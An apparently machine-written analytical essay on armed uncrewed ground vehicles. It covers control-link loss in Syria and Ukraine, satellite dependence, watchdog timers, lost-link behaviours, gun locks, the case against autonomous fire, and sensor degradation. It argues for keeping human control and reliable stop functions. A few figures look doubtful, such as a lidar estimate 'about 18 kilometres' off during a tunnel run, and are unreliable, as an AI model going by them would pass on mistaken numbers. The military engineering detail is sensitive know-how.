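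Engineers usually treat obstacles statistically, by adding a random variation, known as shadowing, to the average signal at a given distance. Rhattoy and Zatni list outdoor values of 4 to 12 decibels for the standard deviation of shadowing. If it is 8 decibels and the average signal is 12 decibels stronger than the radio needs, the link fails in about 7 per cent of places. If the crew then lowers the antenna from 2 metres to 0.5 metres, the signal loses those 12 decibels and the link fails in half of places. The robot will then almost certainly lose contact somewhere along its route.

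Jamming makes all this worse. A receiver needs the operator's signal to stand out from everything else on the channel, but as a vehicle drives away from its operator and towards the enemy, that signal weakens and the enemy's jamming gets stronger. Ukrainian operators also struggle with "electronic fratricide", in which their own side's equipment degrades their radio control, according to Jorge Rivero's Modern War Institute article.

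### The Uran-9 in Syria

The most detailed public figures on an armed robot losing its link come from the Syrian trial of Russia's Uran-9, a small remote-controlled tank with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*.

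An itemised list of faults on the military blog btvtinfo (2019) appears to follow Anisimov's paper most closely, though it does not name him. It puts the average range of sustained control at 300 to 500 metres from the forward control point in an area with low-rise buildings. The testers recorded 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. Together these losses lasted at most 197 minutes, including up to 180 minutes for the two long ones.

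The vehicle's promoters had claimed a much longer range. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, gives a design range of 3 kilometres, or up to 6 for a team of the vehicles, and Keller (2018), in *Russia’s Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage*, gives 2,800 metres. For the trial itself, Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) gives a range of only 33 to 54 metres among high-rise buildings. That is probably a mistake. Somebody may have converted 300 to 500 metres to yards, which gives 328 to 547, and lost a digit.

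The claimed range of 3 kilometres and the measured range of 300 to 500 metres could both be right, because they may describe different terrain. Bendett points out that a Russian video showed the Uran-9 on a large field with few obstacles. If signal power there falls with the fourth power of distance, a radio that only just reaches 3 kilometres has 31 to 40 decibels to spare at 300 to 500 metres. In Syria, the buildings and any interference would have had to weaken the signal by that much. That is a large loss for low houses to cause, so the 3-kilometre figure may have been optimistic even for a field.

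Anisimov's figures are more believable than most in this field because he worked for the ministry that was buying the vehicle and had little reason to invent faults. But they can't be turned into a failure rate, because none of these accounts includes how long the vehicles operated. Nineteen losses would be one about every two and a half hours if the vehicles ran for 50 hours, but one about every 53 hours if they ran for 1,000. Keller adds that it is unclear what "loss of control" meant, though he takes it to mean that the robot simply stopped. The same list of problems also includes cannon stoppages and faults in the missile launch circuits.

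According to Bendett, Anisimov concluded that uncrewed vehicles could not take part effectively in combat for another 10 to 15 years, which Ukraine has already shown to be too pessimistic. Anisimov's advice to use such robots from a fixed spot, with repair crews nearby, has held up better. NC13 says it used the robot at the crossroads in much the same way.

### What Ukrainian crews report

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication "the most important and most difficult issue" for ground robots. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, he says terrain, buildings and tree lines constantly interfere with the signal, and a robot that loses its control channel either stops or goes uncontrolled.

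A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, identified only as Eugene, described one such mission to David Kirichenko, who was writing for the think tank CEPA. Eugene was navigating for another unit, which relied entirely on Starlink, while its robot carried a wounded soldier across 1.7 kilometres of exposed ground. He says the connection dropped every five metres and the trip took two and a half hours. Taken literally, that means about 340 interruptions, or one every 26 seconds. He believes the robot survived by luck and that 95 out of 100 missions like it would fail.

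The figure of 95 is a guess, and this robot was carrying a casualty, not a gun. Still, the story shows that even brief link failures can do harm. Each interruption may have lasted only seconds, but together they slowed the robot to less than 0.7 kilometres an hour in full view of Russian drones.

An article from the Lowy Institute cites an officer who said that in some conditions Ukrainian ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. The article attributes these failures to Russian drones and rough terrain and discusses communications separately, so the figure is not a measure of lost links. It is unknown how many of the failures involved a lost link. If a robot stops because its signal has dropped and a drone then destroys it, the crew will probably record a loss to a drone.

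Soldiers tend to see drones as the main threat. The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* quotes one from the 3rd Assault Brigade who calls small explosive drones "the number-one threat", but it also lists connectivity among the biggest challenges. Beskrestnov blames a wider range of problems in dev.ua's *We want robots to take the first blow*. He says an earlier wave of ground robots disappointed the army because crews lacked training, commanders misunderstood how to use the machines, and manufacturers provided no repair teams. Units abandoned robots with minor faults because they had no spare parts.

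This is compatible with Rivero's experience in Afghanistan, where lost line of sight was the main problem. His team did not face swarms of explosive drones, and a bad link will be the biggest problem wherever the enemy has few other ways to stop a robot.

### Other ways to reach the vehicle

Many units no longer rely on a single radio. Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine's advanced UGVs execute missions* reports that engineers in the Donetsk region told Forbes they convert all their machines to digital links such as Starlink and LTE, the 4G mobile phone standard, to get past Russian jamming.

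A satellite terminal solves the problem of hills and distance because its signal comes from above. But it needs a clear view of the sky, and Eugene says that trees interfere with it. Jamming of satellite navigation also interferes with it, because the terminal uses GPS to locate itself and find its satellites. Heavy jamming can cut the link completely. The terminal is also exposed to enemy fire because it sits on the outside of the vehicle. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (2026), soldiers who have recovered a robot near Pokrovsk point out a wrecked wheel and say that "the Starlink is gone."

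Mobile phone networks have tall masts, and under the two-ray formula a higher antenna gives a stronger signal. But masts need electricity and a connection to the rest of the network, and a crew near the front cannot count on either.

Relays extend range by shortening each hop or raising one of the antennas. Eugene's unit uses a mesh network, in which each radio passes on the others' messages, and sometimes sends a second robot ahead as a relay. He puts the usual range at about 7 kilometres, or 30 with a transmitter on a small aircraft. That gain is plausible because range in the two-ray formula grows with the square root of antenna height, so going from 7 to 30 kilometres takes about 18 times the height, such as 90 metres instead of 5. A small aircraft can easily fly that high, but it has to stay up through bad weather and enemy fire for as long as the robot is out.

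Optical fibre avoids jamming altogether, and another Lowy Institute article describes fibre-optic drones used to hunt anything that comes near the front. But on the ground, the cable can catch on rubble and branches. Eugene's crews already find stray electric cables and abandoned power lines tangled in their robots' running gear, and a robot trailing its own fibre could easily run over it on the way back.

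| Link | What it fixes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Needs no outside network | Low antennas, obstacles, jamming |
| Satellite terminal | Hills and distance | Trees, heavy jamming, damage to the terminal, a decision by the provider |
| Mobile phone network | Distance, thanks to tall masts | Damage to masts, power cuts, jamming |
| Ground or airborne relay | Hills, buildings, low antennas | Loss of the relay, bad weather, jamming |
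| Optical fibre | Jamming and lost line of sight | Snags and breaks, limited length |
| Several links with automatic switching | The failure of any one link | Anything that stops all of them |

Fibre is the best link for an armed robot on a short, clear route to a fixed position. On longer routes, it is sensible to use several links. Eugene's supply robot has 16 connection points and switches automatically to whichever works best.

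### Backups that fail together

Sixteen connection points may not give a robot sixteen independent links, because one cause can stop several at once. Suppose a robot has three links, each down 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or about a minute and a half a day. Now suppose each link is still down 10 per cent of the time, but 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a cause that stops all three. The robot is then out of contact for at least 2 per cent of the time, or about half an hour a day, which is some 20 times as long.

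Many things could cause a vehicle's links to fail together. Jamming satellite navigation can stop a Starlink terminal from working and send a relay drone off course. Woodland can block both radio and satellite signals. The links may all run on one battery, and a single explosion can tear off all the antennas. The links may also all connect to one operator in one dugout.

A supplier can also be a common cause of lost links. In early February 2026 SpaceX, which runs Starlink, began to admit only terminals on an approved list, which cut off the Russian army. The Greek news site Reporter says that equipment heavily dependent on Starlink, such as ground drones, became much less useful. Ukraine's Joint Forces Group, quoted in UNN's *Starlink shutdown paralyzed key tactic of Russian troops*, said that the Russians could no longer keep in touch with small assault groups in real time, though it attributed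 this partly to bad weather. The Joint Forces Group is fighting Russia, but a sudden loss of control would be expected in an army that had built its command system on a service it was not supposed to have.

On the night of 14 October, Ukrainian terminals with Starshield, the military service package, also began to lose their connection in flight. SpaceX had imposed a speed limit of 160 kilometres an hour on all of them without warning, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek account of an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka. Units lost drones worth millions of dollars before the company lifted the limit a week later. The exact limit is uncertain, because EMPR's *Starlink Issues Cancel Ukraine Drone Missions* reports interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour.

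No ground robot in Ukraine drives nearly that fast, and the limit would have affected one only through a relay aircraft that used Starshield. The limit still matters here because SpaceX changed the behaviour of every such terminal at the same moment. A second Starlink terminal gives a robot a spare if the first breaks, but a decision by SpaceX can affect both.

### How often armed robots lose control

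Nobody has published a figure for how often armed ground vehicles lose their link, and even the number of armed missions is uncertain. War on the Rocks puts combat at 2 per cent of ground-robot missions, apparently in one formation, while Major Rovensky's figures leave 28 per cent for combat and "special" tasks together. Even with a full count of lost links on armed missions, the failure rate would differ by a factor of 14 depending on which share was used to estimate the number of missions.

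Link loss would be better measured per hour than per mission, because a robot that guards a road for two days has far more time to lose its link than one that fires for ten minutes and leaves. Some units already record operating hours. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said one supply robot made 18 trips in a month and was on the move for 88.5 hours, or almost five hours a trip. An army could publish the same totals for armed robots and list the hours with a loaded weapon separately.

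It would also have to define what counts as a loss. A two-second gap is a nuisance on an empty road but could be serious while the gun is firing. The most useful record would therefore give the start and length of every gap in valid commands, which links were working, whether the weapon was armed and what the vehicle did next. Length matters because, as the Uran-9 figures suggest, a couple of long losses can matter more than many short ones.

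The cause is harder to establish. When the Starshield terminals began to fail in October, one Ukrainian unit at first blamed the weather. Crews under fire will make many such mistakes, so someone would need to check their reports against the radio logs. Those logs are hard to compare across units because Eugene's company and others write their own control software and Ukraine has no standard national system.

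Both the vehicle and the operator's station would have to log link losses. Vehicles that lose their link at a critical moment are often never recovered, so a count based only on recovered vehicles would make the link look more reliable than it is.

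## What a vehicle does when it cannot be recalled or shut down

A crew that loses contact with an armed robot usually wants to stop it, but a stop command travels over the same link as every other command and won't arrive if that link has failed. A backup radio may have failed too. Walking to the robot to switch it off is seldom practical. The operator of the crossroads robot was about 10 kilometres away, a two-hour walk even if no one was shooting.

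The vehicle therefore has to start the shutdown itself, in response to something it can detect without outside help. The usual trigger is the absence of an expected signal.

### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer is a clock on the vehicle that counts down towards zero and starts again whenever a valid signal arrives. On an armed robot it would work roughly like this:

1. The operator's station sends a short message several times a second, even when the operator is not touching the controls.
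2. Each message carries a cryptographic code that shows it came from the station, and a time or running number, so that the vehicle can reject an old message that somebody has recorded and sent again.
3. The vehicle checks each message and restarts the countdown if the message is valid.
4. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer cuts the firing circuit, which ends any burst in progress and blocks the trigger.
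5. The timer then brakes the vehicle, or starts whatever other lost-link behaviour the crew has chosen.
6. When the signal comes back, the gun stays locked until the operator deliberately arms it again.

The last step protects anyone who happens to be standing next to the robot when the link returns.

The timer needs its own circuit, separate from the computer that drives the vehicle, so that the countdown continues if the computer freezes. Designers also prefer brakes and firing locks that need power to release, so that a flat battery or a severed cable leaves the vehicle stopped and the gun locked. Lorry parking brakes work the same way, with a spring that clamps them shut unless air pressure holds it back.

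A timer of this kind detects silence but may miss delay, because a slow link could still carry enough short messages to keep restarting the countdown. StrategyPage's *Syrian Reality Defeats Russian Robotank* (2019), which gives no sources, reports that the Uran-9 often took several seconds, and sometimes up to a minute, to act on a command, and seemed to ignore some commands altogether. An order to fire that arrives a minute late is dangerous, because a man walking at 5 km/h has moved about 80 metres by then and somebody else may be standing where he was. The vehicle should therefore check the age of every command and discard old ones, except stop commands, which are still worth obeying late.

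### How long to wait

At 7 km/h, a vehicle covers about 10 metres in 5 seconds, 117 metres in a minute and more than 10 kilometres in 90 minutes. These distances favour a very short timer after contact is lost, but most interruptions end by themselves, so a very short timer would often trigger unnecessarily.

Operators in Syria lost control of the Uran-9 for short periods 17 times and for long periods twice, which shows the trade-off. The exact lengths are not public, so suppose the short losses were spread evenly between zero and 60 seconds, the long ones lasted the full 90 minutes, and the vehicle was driving at 7 km/h each time.

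| Timer | Stops | Stops during losses of under a minute | Longest drive without control | Total distance without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 18 | about 16 | 10 m | about 180 m |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 0 | 117 m | about 1.2 km |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10.5 km | about 22 km |

The 5-second timer cuts the distance the vehicle drives without control by a factor of more than 100, but about 16 of the 18 stops it triggers happen when the link is about to come back.

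The delay from a needless stop depends on how the vehicle restarts. If it moves off as soon as the link returns, those 16 stops add about seven minutes in all. If the crew needs two minutes of checks before each restart, they add another half an hour, and a vehicle standing still that long on a road watched by drones can easily be lost. For the Ukrainian casualty robot whose link dropped every five metres, two-minute checks would have added 11 hours to the trip if each of its roughly 340 interruptions had set off the timer. So it makes sense to let a vehicle drive on with few checks after a short gap, as long as the gun stays locked.

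The gun needs a shorter link-loss timer than the tracks because a machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute can fire 50 in five seconds, but only five in half a second. A short timer is also less of a drawback for the gun, since a remote operator who has lost the picture cannot aim anyway. Reasonable starting values would be half a second for the gun and 5 or 10 seconds for the tracks, though the right figures depend on the terrain and on how the vehicle's link tends to fail.

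### Where the vehicle should go

Once the timer has run out, stopping is only one of the options.

| Lost-link behaviour | Harm it avoids | Harm it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: brake at once, wherever the vehicle is | A runaway vehicle | A blocked road, and a loaded weapon that the enemy or a curious villager can reach |
| Hold position: stay at an assigned post with the sensors on | Loss of the post, or a drive through unknown ground | A flat battery, a target that never moves, and danger to the crew that must come and fetch it |
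| Retrace the route | Capture, and a dangerous walk for a recovery crew | Collisions with people or mines that have appeared since, and a trail that leads the enemy to the operators |
| Continue the mission | A failed mission, or a long wait in the open | A vehicle that moves further from help on orders that may be out of date |
| Disable itself: erase its codes and wreck or lock the gun | Enemy use of the gun or radio | Loss of a working vehicle to a false alarm, and injuries to anyone nearby if it uses explosives |

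Small drones are programmed to circle or fly home when they lose their control link, according to StrategyPage. This is easier in the air, where there is little to hit. A ground vehicle has to get back past the wall or ditch that may have cut its link, and a small error in its estimated position can make it miss the gap it came through.

The THeMIS, a tracked robot made by Milrem Robotics, can already complete a pre-defined route by itself, according to Shephard Media's *Ukraine’s ground robot army still finding its feet*. A Ukrainian start-up is developing software that lets a robot navigate without an operator. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* says that connection failures often strand expensive machines in tree lines and ruins, although the start-up was seeking $1 million from investors and had an incentive to stress the problem.

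When a vehicle loses its link, reversing a short way along its own tracks is often a good first move. If the link worked a minute ago and 100 metres back, the vehicle has a decent chance of finding the signal there again without going all the way home. This works best when hills or buildings are blocking the signal. It works less well against jamming, which can cover the whole route, and not at all if an explosion has torn off the antenna.

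Halting is better on a village street, where a vehicle moving by itself could hit somebody. Holding position suits a robot that has already reached its post. Continuing the mission makes sense for a robot carrying water but is hard to justify for one carrying a machine gun that nobody can control.

Self-destruction should be the last resort. If the Uran-9 had been set to blow itself up five seconds after losing its link, it would probably have been destroyed the first time the link dropped. A crew can also set the behaviours to happen in sequence. The gun locks almost at once, the vehicle halts after a few seconds and reverses after some minutes, and it erases its codes only after several hours or when somebody forces the casing open.

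To recover a stranded vehicle, someone may have to walk up to it while its gun is loaded. Locking the firing circuit does not fully protect that person, because an operator who does not know anyone is there might arm the gun when the link returns. The vehicle needs an external switch that physically breaks the firing circuit and that no radio signal can override. An enemy soldier could also use the switch, but only to stop the gun from firing.

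### What is known about real vehicles

Published lost-link settings for armed ground robots are hard to find. UNITED24 Media lists one for the Uran-9, "limited autonomous capabilities if signal lost", which could mean anything from braking to driving home. The next item on the list is "some limited ability to detect, identify and engage enemy forces" without manual direction. If both items are accurate, it matters a great deal whether the vehicle can engage people while the signal is lost, but this is unclear from the list.

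The best public description of what Ukraine's robots do when they lose their link is still Beskrestnov's remark that a robot either stops or goes uncontrolled. A working watchdog timer should prevent a robot from going uncontrolled, so some of these machines probably have no timer or an unreliable one. The details may well be in manuals that only buyers see. Keeping them there is reasonable, since an enemy who knows how a robot behaves without its link can prepare for it.

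Official rules give little guidance on vehicles that cannot be recalled or shut down. The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". It also repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It refers designers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for finding hazards and reducing their risk. The directive sets no timeout and does not explain how to deactivate a vehicle that nobody can reach.

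Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, examined an unmanned civilian truck that follows road crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. They used ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. The truck must enter a mode called Safe Halt, without needing a command, if it leaves the limits of its design or can no longer detect the vehicle it is supposed to follow.

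The truck is only partly comparable to an armed robot. The team decided that detecting obstacles in the truck's path needed no special safety measures beyond ordinary quality control, because people can generally get out of the way of something so slow. People cannot avoid machine-gun fire this way, and on a battlefield some of them may be lying wounded on the track, unable to avoid even the vehicle.

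### Driving with the gun locked

The timers for firing and driving already differ, and the permissions to fire and to drive should be separate too, because a mistaken burst of fire can kill several people, while a driving error usually means the army loses a vehicle.

In this design, the computer that drives the vehicle has no connection to the trigger. The firing circuit closes only if it receives both a fire command and a fresh arming signal from the operator. When the gun's timer runs out, the circuit opens and, ideally, a mechanical lock also blocks the gun. The vehicle can then keep driving for hours, but the gun cannot fire, even if the navigation software has a serious fault.

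Stolte and colleagues found a similar advantage in their truck. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. At first, the cameras, the control software, the steering and everything else involved in keeping the truck out of the traffic lanes had to meet strict requirements. The team then limited how far the automated system could turn the wheels, so a truck that strayed would drift slowly into the next lane and other drivers would have more time to react. The D rating moved to the steering limit, and the requirement not to cross the line dropped to B.

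A lock on the trigger serves a similar purpose. Engineers can test its small circuit thoroughly instead of having to prove that the navigation software will never make a mistake that fires the gun.

Ukrainian manufacturers already partly separate the gun from the chassis. The TerMIT, a Ukrainian ground robot, carries gun modules from other companies, including DevDroid's module with a 12.7 mm Browning, according to ITC.ua. This makes separate circuits easier to build, but it could also leave a gun that doesn't stop when the link is lost. The chassis maker may assume that the gun has its own timer, while the gun maker assumes that the chassis will signal the loss. The modules also offer programmed firing modes. If the link drops during a programme, the gun should stop, because the operator can no longer see who has walked into its path.

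### Letting the machine take over the gun

A robot that locks its gun whenever it loses its link gives the enemy a reason to jam it. One jammer could disarm every radio-controlled robot in range, and the enemy could attack immediately afterward. If the robot could go on selecting targets by itself, jamming would help the enemy much less.

A vehicle that switches to autonomous fire when it loses its link gains authority just when nobody can correct it. The operator could not tell it that a friendly patrol had gone forward or that both sides had agreed to a truce to collect the dead. A blast that destroys the antenna may also crack a camera. An enemy with a jammer can also choose when the switch happens, including when the vehicle is facing its own side's soldiers.

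The risk to civilians also grows with the length of the outage. If an average of one civilian a day walks into the area at random times, as in the earlier example of the wood, the chance that at least one arrives during a 90-minute outage is about 6 per cent (1 − e^(−1/16)). During a one-minute outage, it is about 0.07 per cent.

American policy used to deal with this case directly. If communications failed or degraded, the 2012 directive (reproduced by Lawfare) barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such sentence.

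The change may be smaller than it looks, because a robot that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode. Under the 2023 text, it therefore loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and, if it is meant to fire at people, needs the full senior review. But engineers now have to work out from the definitions a prohibition that the 2012 text stated directly. Restoring the old sentence would be an easy improvement to make in the update the White House has ordered.

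Even under the old rule, a robot could keep engaging a target that the operator had selected before the link dropped. Wood and colleagues discuss weapons that lose their operator under "last mile targeting", separately from weapons that are autonomous for the whole engagement. Continuing is sensible for a missile a few seconds from a tank, but when a robot is watching a trench, the operator's choice goes out of date within minutes because the targeted person may have surrendered. When the target is a person, permission to fire should lapse within seconds of the link failing. Incoming explosive drones are an easier case because they cannot surrender, although bullets that miss them can still endanger people where they land.

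The case for locking the gun when jamming cuts the link is stronger where people are the targets. Locking it leaves a gap in the defence, but a commander who knows this will happen can prepare with a fibre-optic link, a second robot on a different kind of link, or soldiers further back. If the gun stays active, the vehicle may fail to recognise a surrender, and a commander cannot plan for that in the same way.

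### When the stop function fails

The stop function itself can fail. The contacts in the firing circuit can weld together, so the lock no longer opens the circuit. A programming error can restart the countdown when no message has arrived. The brakes can slip on a muddy slope.

Many of these faults go unnoticed until the crew needs the lock. Suppose that a hidden fault disables the lock once in every 1,000 days of use, on average. If the crew tests it every 30 days, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of 15 days, so the lock is out of action about 1.5 per cent of the time. Testing every morning reduces this to 0.05 per cent. The test takes a minute or two. With the gun unloaded, the crew cuts the signal and checks that the firing circuit opens.

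The opposite fault, stopping without cause, can also make the gun more dangerous, even though it looks safer. A robot that keeps stopping in the open gets destroyed, and a crew that has lost a few robots this way will be tempted to lengthen the timer or bypass it.

The display matters almost as much as the lock. Stolte and colleagues required their truck to prevent unintended changes of mode, carry out intended ones and show its actual mode, because a wrong display could by itself lead to the truck entering a live traffic lane. If an armed robot's screen reads "safe" while the gun can still fire, a soldier who walks up to recover the robot could be killed. The display should therefore show what a sensor measures at the firing circuit. A display that merely repeats the operator's last command will be wrong whenever the robot fails to carry out that command.

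The project's experts underestimated how much work the truck's control logic and displays would need, and the team warned that expert knowledge alone might miss dangerous scenarios. An armed robot has more operating modes and drives on much worse roads than this truck, which had four modes and never left the edge of the motorway. Software updates can also undo earlier work, so the Department of Defense directive requires testers to check after each change that critical safety features have not degraded.

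### When an enemy uses the stop function

An enemy can misuse a stop function by stopping the robot when its crew needs it or by capturing the robot once it has stopped.

The code in each message prevents an enemy without the secret key that generates the codes from forging commands to drive the vehicle or fire its gun. But no code can prevent jamming, and on a vehicle with a watchdog timer, jamming has much the same effect as a forged stop command. Designers accept that a vehicle halted by jamming may be lost, because one that keeps driving without its link may carry its gun into a village.

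The enemy may also capture a halted robot, along with its gun, radio and cryptographic keys. If every vehicle in a brigade uses the same key, capturing one puts all the others at risk, so each vehicle needs its own key, which the operators can cancel as soon as they lose the vehicle. The American directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or interference by "unauthorized parties" could do, so a robot with a heavy machine gun needs much more protection than one that fires smoke.

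A manufacturer with remote access for maintenance could also stop a robot, and so could anyone who broke into the manufacturer's systems. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is meant to prevent this for American forces. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a military AI system. The memorandum also requires these systems to be "steerable, and controllable", so it does not forbid a stop function that the army controls.

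A contract can bar a company from holding a remote off switch, but it can do little about an enemy's jammer, which can degrade any robot that depends on radio. Read strictly, such a clause could even push designers towards robots that keep fighting without a link, because those are the hardest for an enemy to disable, though they would also be the hardest for their own side to stop.

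## Degraded sensors and lost position

A vehicle that has lost its link and is driving itself back relies entirely on its own sensors. An operator with a good link depends on the same sensors, because they supply everything on the screen. A timer can detect a lost link, but a faulty sensor often keeps delivering data that look normal.

### Cameras and thermal crossover

Daylight cameras give the most detail, but they need light and a clear view. *TOMD* (2025), a set of trail recordings from a robot that carried a light meter, shows that pictures turn noisy and lose important detail when there is too little light. Low sun washes the picture out, fog and dust flatten the contrast, and a splash of mud can cover the lens. Cold can also degrade the picture. *One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) describes driving a half-tonne robot through a Canadian forest in all seasons.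 At −25 °C, one camera's automatic exposure failed and it sent only overexposed pictures.

A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it works in the dark. It also works through most smoke. According to *SmokeSeer* (2025), smoke particles scatter visible light but hardly affect the longer wavelengths these cameras use, except close to a fire, where the smoke itself is hot. Fires are common on battlefields, and armies also make smokescreens that block infrared.

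People usually stand out well in thermal images, as *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) notes, but only because their apparent temperature differs from the background's. Apparent temperature, which is what the camera measures, depends on how warm a surface is, how well its material emits heat and what it reflects from the sky or sun. In thermal crossover, a person and the ground behind them have nearly the same apparent temperature, so the person fades from the image even though the camera is working properly.

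On a warm day, a thermal camera can lose a person against the ground twice. Suppose a man's clothing stays at 27 °C while bare soil warms steadily from 15 °C at dawn to 40 °C eight hours later, and the software needs a difference of 2 °C to detect him. The soil is within 2 °C of his clothing for about an hour and a quarter in the morning, and it passes through the same range again as it cools. In between, he is cooler than the ground, so software that looks only for warm shapes may also miss him. His face and hands may still stand out, but at several hundred metres they fill very few pixels.

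The turrets in Ukraine that alert the operator to movement or heat could therefore miss a man lying still during thermal crossover. A daylight camera can compensate in the morning, but the evening crossover may come at dusk, when the light is getting too low for that camera.

### Laser scanners and radar

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses. It works in darkness, but the points it records are further apart at longer range. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from a high-quality scanner whose points are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.1 degrees apart vertically. At 100 metres, this scanner records about 14 points on a standing man and two or three on a man lying with his feet towards the vehicle.

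Dust adds false points to a lidar scan and hides real ones. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, fitted lidar to a large dump truck for use on building sites. Nearby dust dominated the scan when the scanner kept the strongest echo of each pulse. Keeping the last echo instead revealed more of the ground and the objects behind the dust. Because dust reflects weakly, the team also filtered out faint points, and a mannequin behind the dust stayed visible.

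A more aggressive filter can delete the things it is supposed to reveal. *IDSOR* (2026) compared several snow filters. One removed 97 per cent of the snow points, but more than half of what it removed was real scenery. The best-balanced filter removed 93 per cent of the snow, and 91 per cent of what it removed was snow. The other 9 per cent could still matter if a man on the ground shows up as only three points.

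Dust weakens a scanner's signal much more at longer range. If dust removes 5 per cent of a pulse's light on the way to an object 1 metre away and back, only about 8 per cent gets through at 50 metres (0.95⁵⁰), on top of the ordinary weakening with range. Tests at close range can therefore understate the effect. *AVD* (2026), a study of a remote-controlled wheelchair, tested a scanner at distances of about a metre or less. Its yield was still 92.6 per cent of the clear-air level in dust and 95.9 per cent in mist. A thin film on the scanner's window cut the yield to 76.6 per cent, and dirt on the window stays there as the vehicle moves.

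Radar is the sensor least affected by fog and smoke. Its waves are millimetres long, far bigger than the airborne particles, so the particles barely affect it, but they degrade lidar more than any other sensor, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). However, radar gives a coarse picture, and echoes that bounce off walls or metal can make it register objects that do not exist. Rough ground can also disrupt it. When Boxan's robot tipped down towards a creek, its flat-scanning radar pointed at the ground on one side and the sky on the other, and the navigation software stopped because it lacked points to match.

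### Keeping track of position

Satellite positioning relies on very weak signals, which trees block and jammers drown out. On their most overgrown forest route, Boxan and colleagues got high-precision fixes for 56 per cent of points with a single-band receiver and 75 per cent with a multi-band one. Spoofing is worse than jamming for an armed vehicle because the receiver keeps reporting a position, but a false one.

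Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning. Together with counters on the wheels, they let a vehicle estimate how far it has moved and in which direction, with no outside signal to jam. But small errors accumulate. Wheels slip on mud, temperature changes shift the sensors' readings, and strong vibration degrades them, as Otsuki's team found on the dump truck.

Visual navigation estimates movement by following landmarks from one picture to the next, and lidar and radar can use their echoes in a similar way. The method works poorly where there is nothing distinctive to follow. Nearby ground, in the lower half of the picture, gives the best measure of forward movement. In the forest trial, one program found 56 per cent of its landmarks there in summer but only 1.8 per cent on winter snow.

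### Results from forest and smoke

Boxan and colleagues recorded 64 kilometres on six routes over a year and compared nine navigation methods with a reference track from three satellite receivers. Position estimates from wheel and inertial sensors alone drifted by an average of 3.6 per cent of the distance travelled, measured over stretches of 100 to 300 metres, and by 5.6 per cent on the worst off-trail route. Lidar methods did better, and one drifted by less than 1 per cent. The best camera method averaged 8.7 per cent before any correction from recognising places it had already passed, so adding a camera often made the estimate worse. The team ran the software on every recorded frame after the drives, so a vehicle computing in real time could do worse.

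Smoke makes lidar positioning less accurate. *AF-RLIO* (2025) reports a test in which a small ground robot drove outdoors among smoke generators, with precise satellite positioning as the reference. The lidar method without radar failed at once and had a position error of 12.8 metres, against 0.55 metres for a system that combined lidar with radar. In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026), a robot drove through the same tunnel in clear air, light smoke and dense smoke, and its lidar map and position estimate degraded progressively.

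Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, also sent a ground robot through tunnels in dense smoke. On one run, the lidar kept delivering scans, but the position calculated from them diverged and was typically about 18 kilometres from the system's final estimate. On the other run, the scans stopped, and the lidar position froze while the robot drove on. The system switched to radar both times.

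The result is promising, but it does not show how accurate the system was, because the tunnels had no independent position reference and the team could only compare its estimates with one another. The final estimate stayed within about 1.1 metres of the radar estimate on the first run, but this is not very surprising because the system was using the radar for 72 per cent of that run.

Older off-road datasets such as RUGD, RELLIS-3D and TartanDrive 2.0 are of little use for studying what a vehicle misses to its sides or how newer radar that also measures height would help in dust. *STONE Dataset* (2026) lists them as having only a forward-facing camera view and no radar of this kind.

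### Faults that give no warning

The two tunnel runs went wrong in different ways. The vehicle can easily detect a stopped scanner by checking the age of the last scan. It is harder to detect a scanner that keeps sending poor scans, or a frozen camera that repeats its last good frame. An operator watching a quiet road may take a long time to realise that the picture is old.

| Sensor | A fault the vehicle can easily notice | A fault it may miss |
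|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Black or missing picture | Frozen picture of an empty road |
| Thermal camera | No signal | A person hidden by thermal crossover |
| Laser scanner | No new scans | A scanner knocked slightly out of line |
| Radar | No echoes | A false object produced by reflections |
| Satellite receiver | No position | A believable false position |
| Wheels and inertial sensors | A dead sensor | Slow drift or slipping wheels |
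| Visual navigation | Too few landmarks | A match with the wrong stretch of forest |

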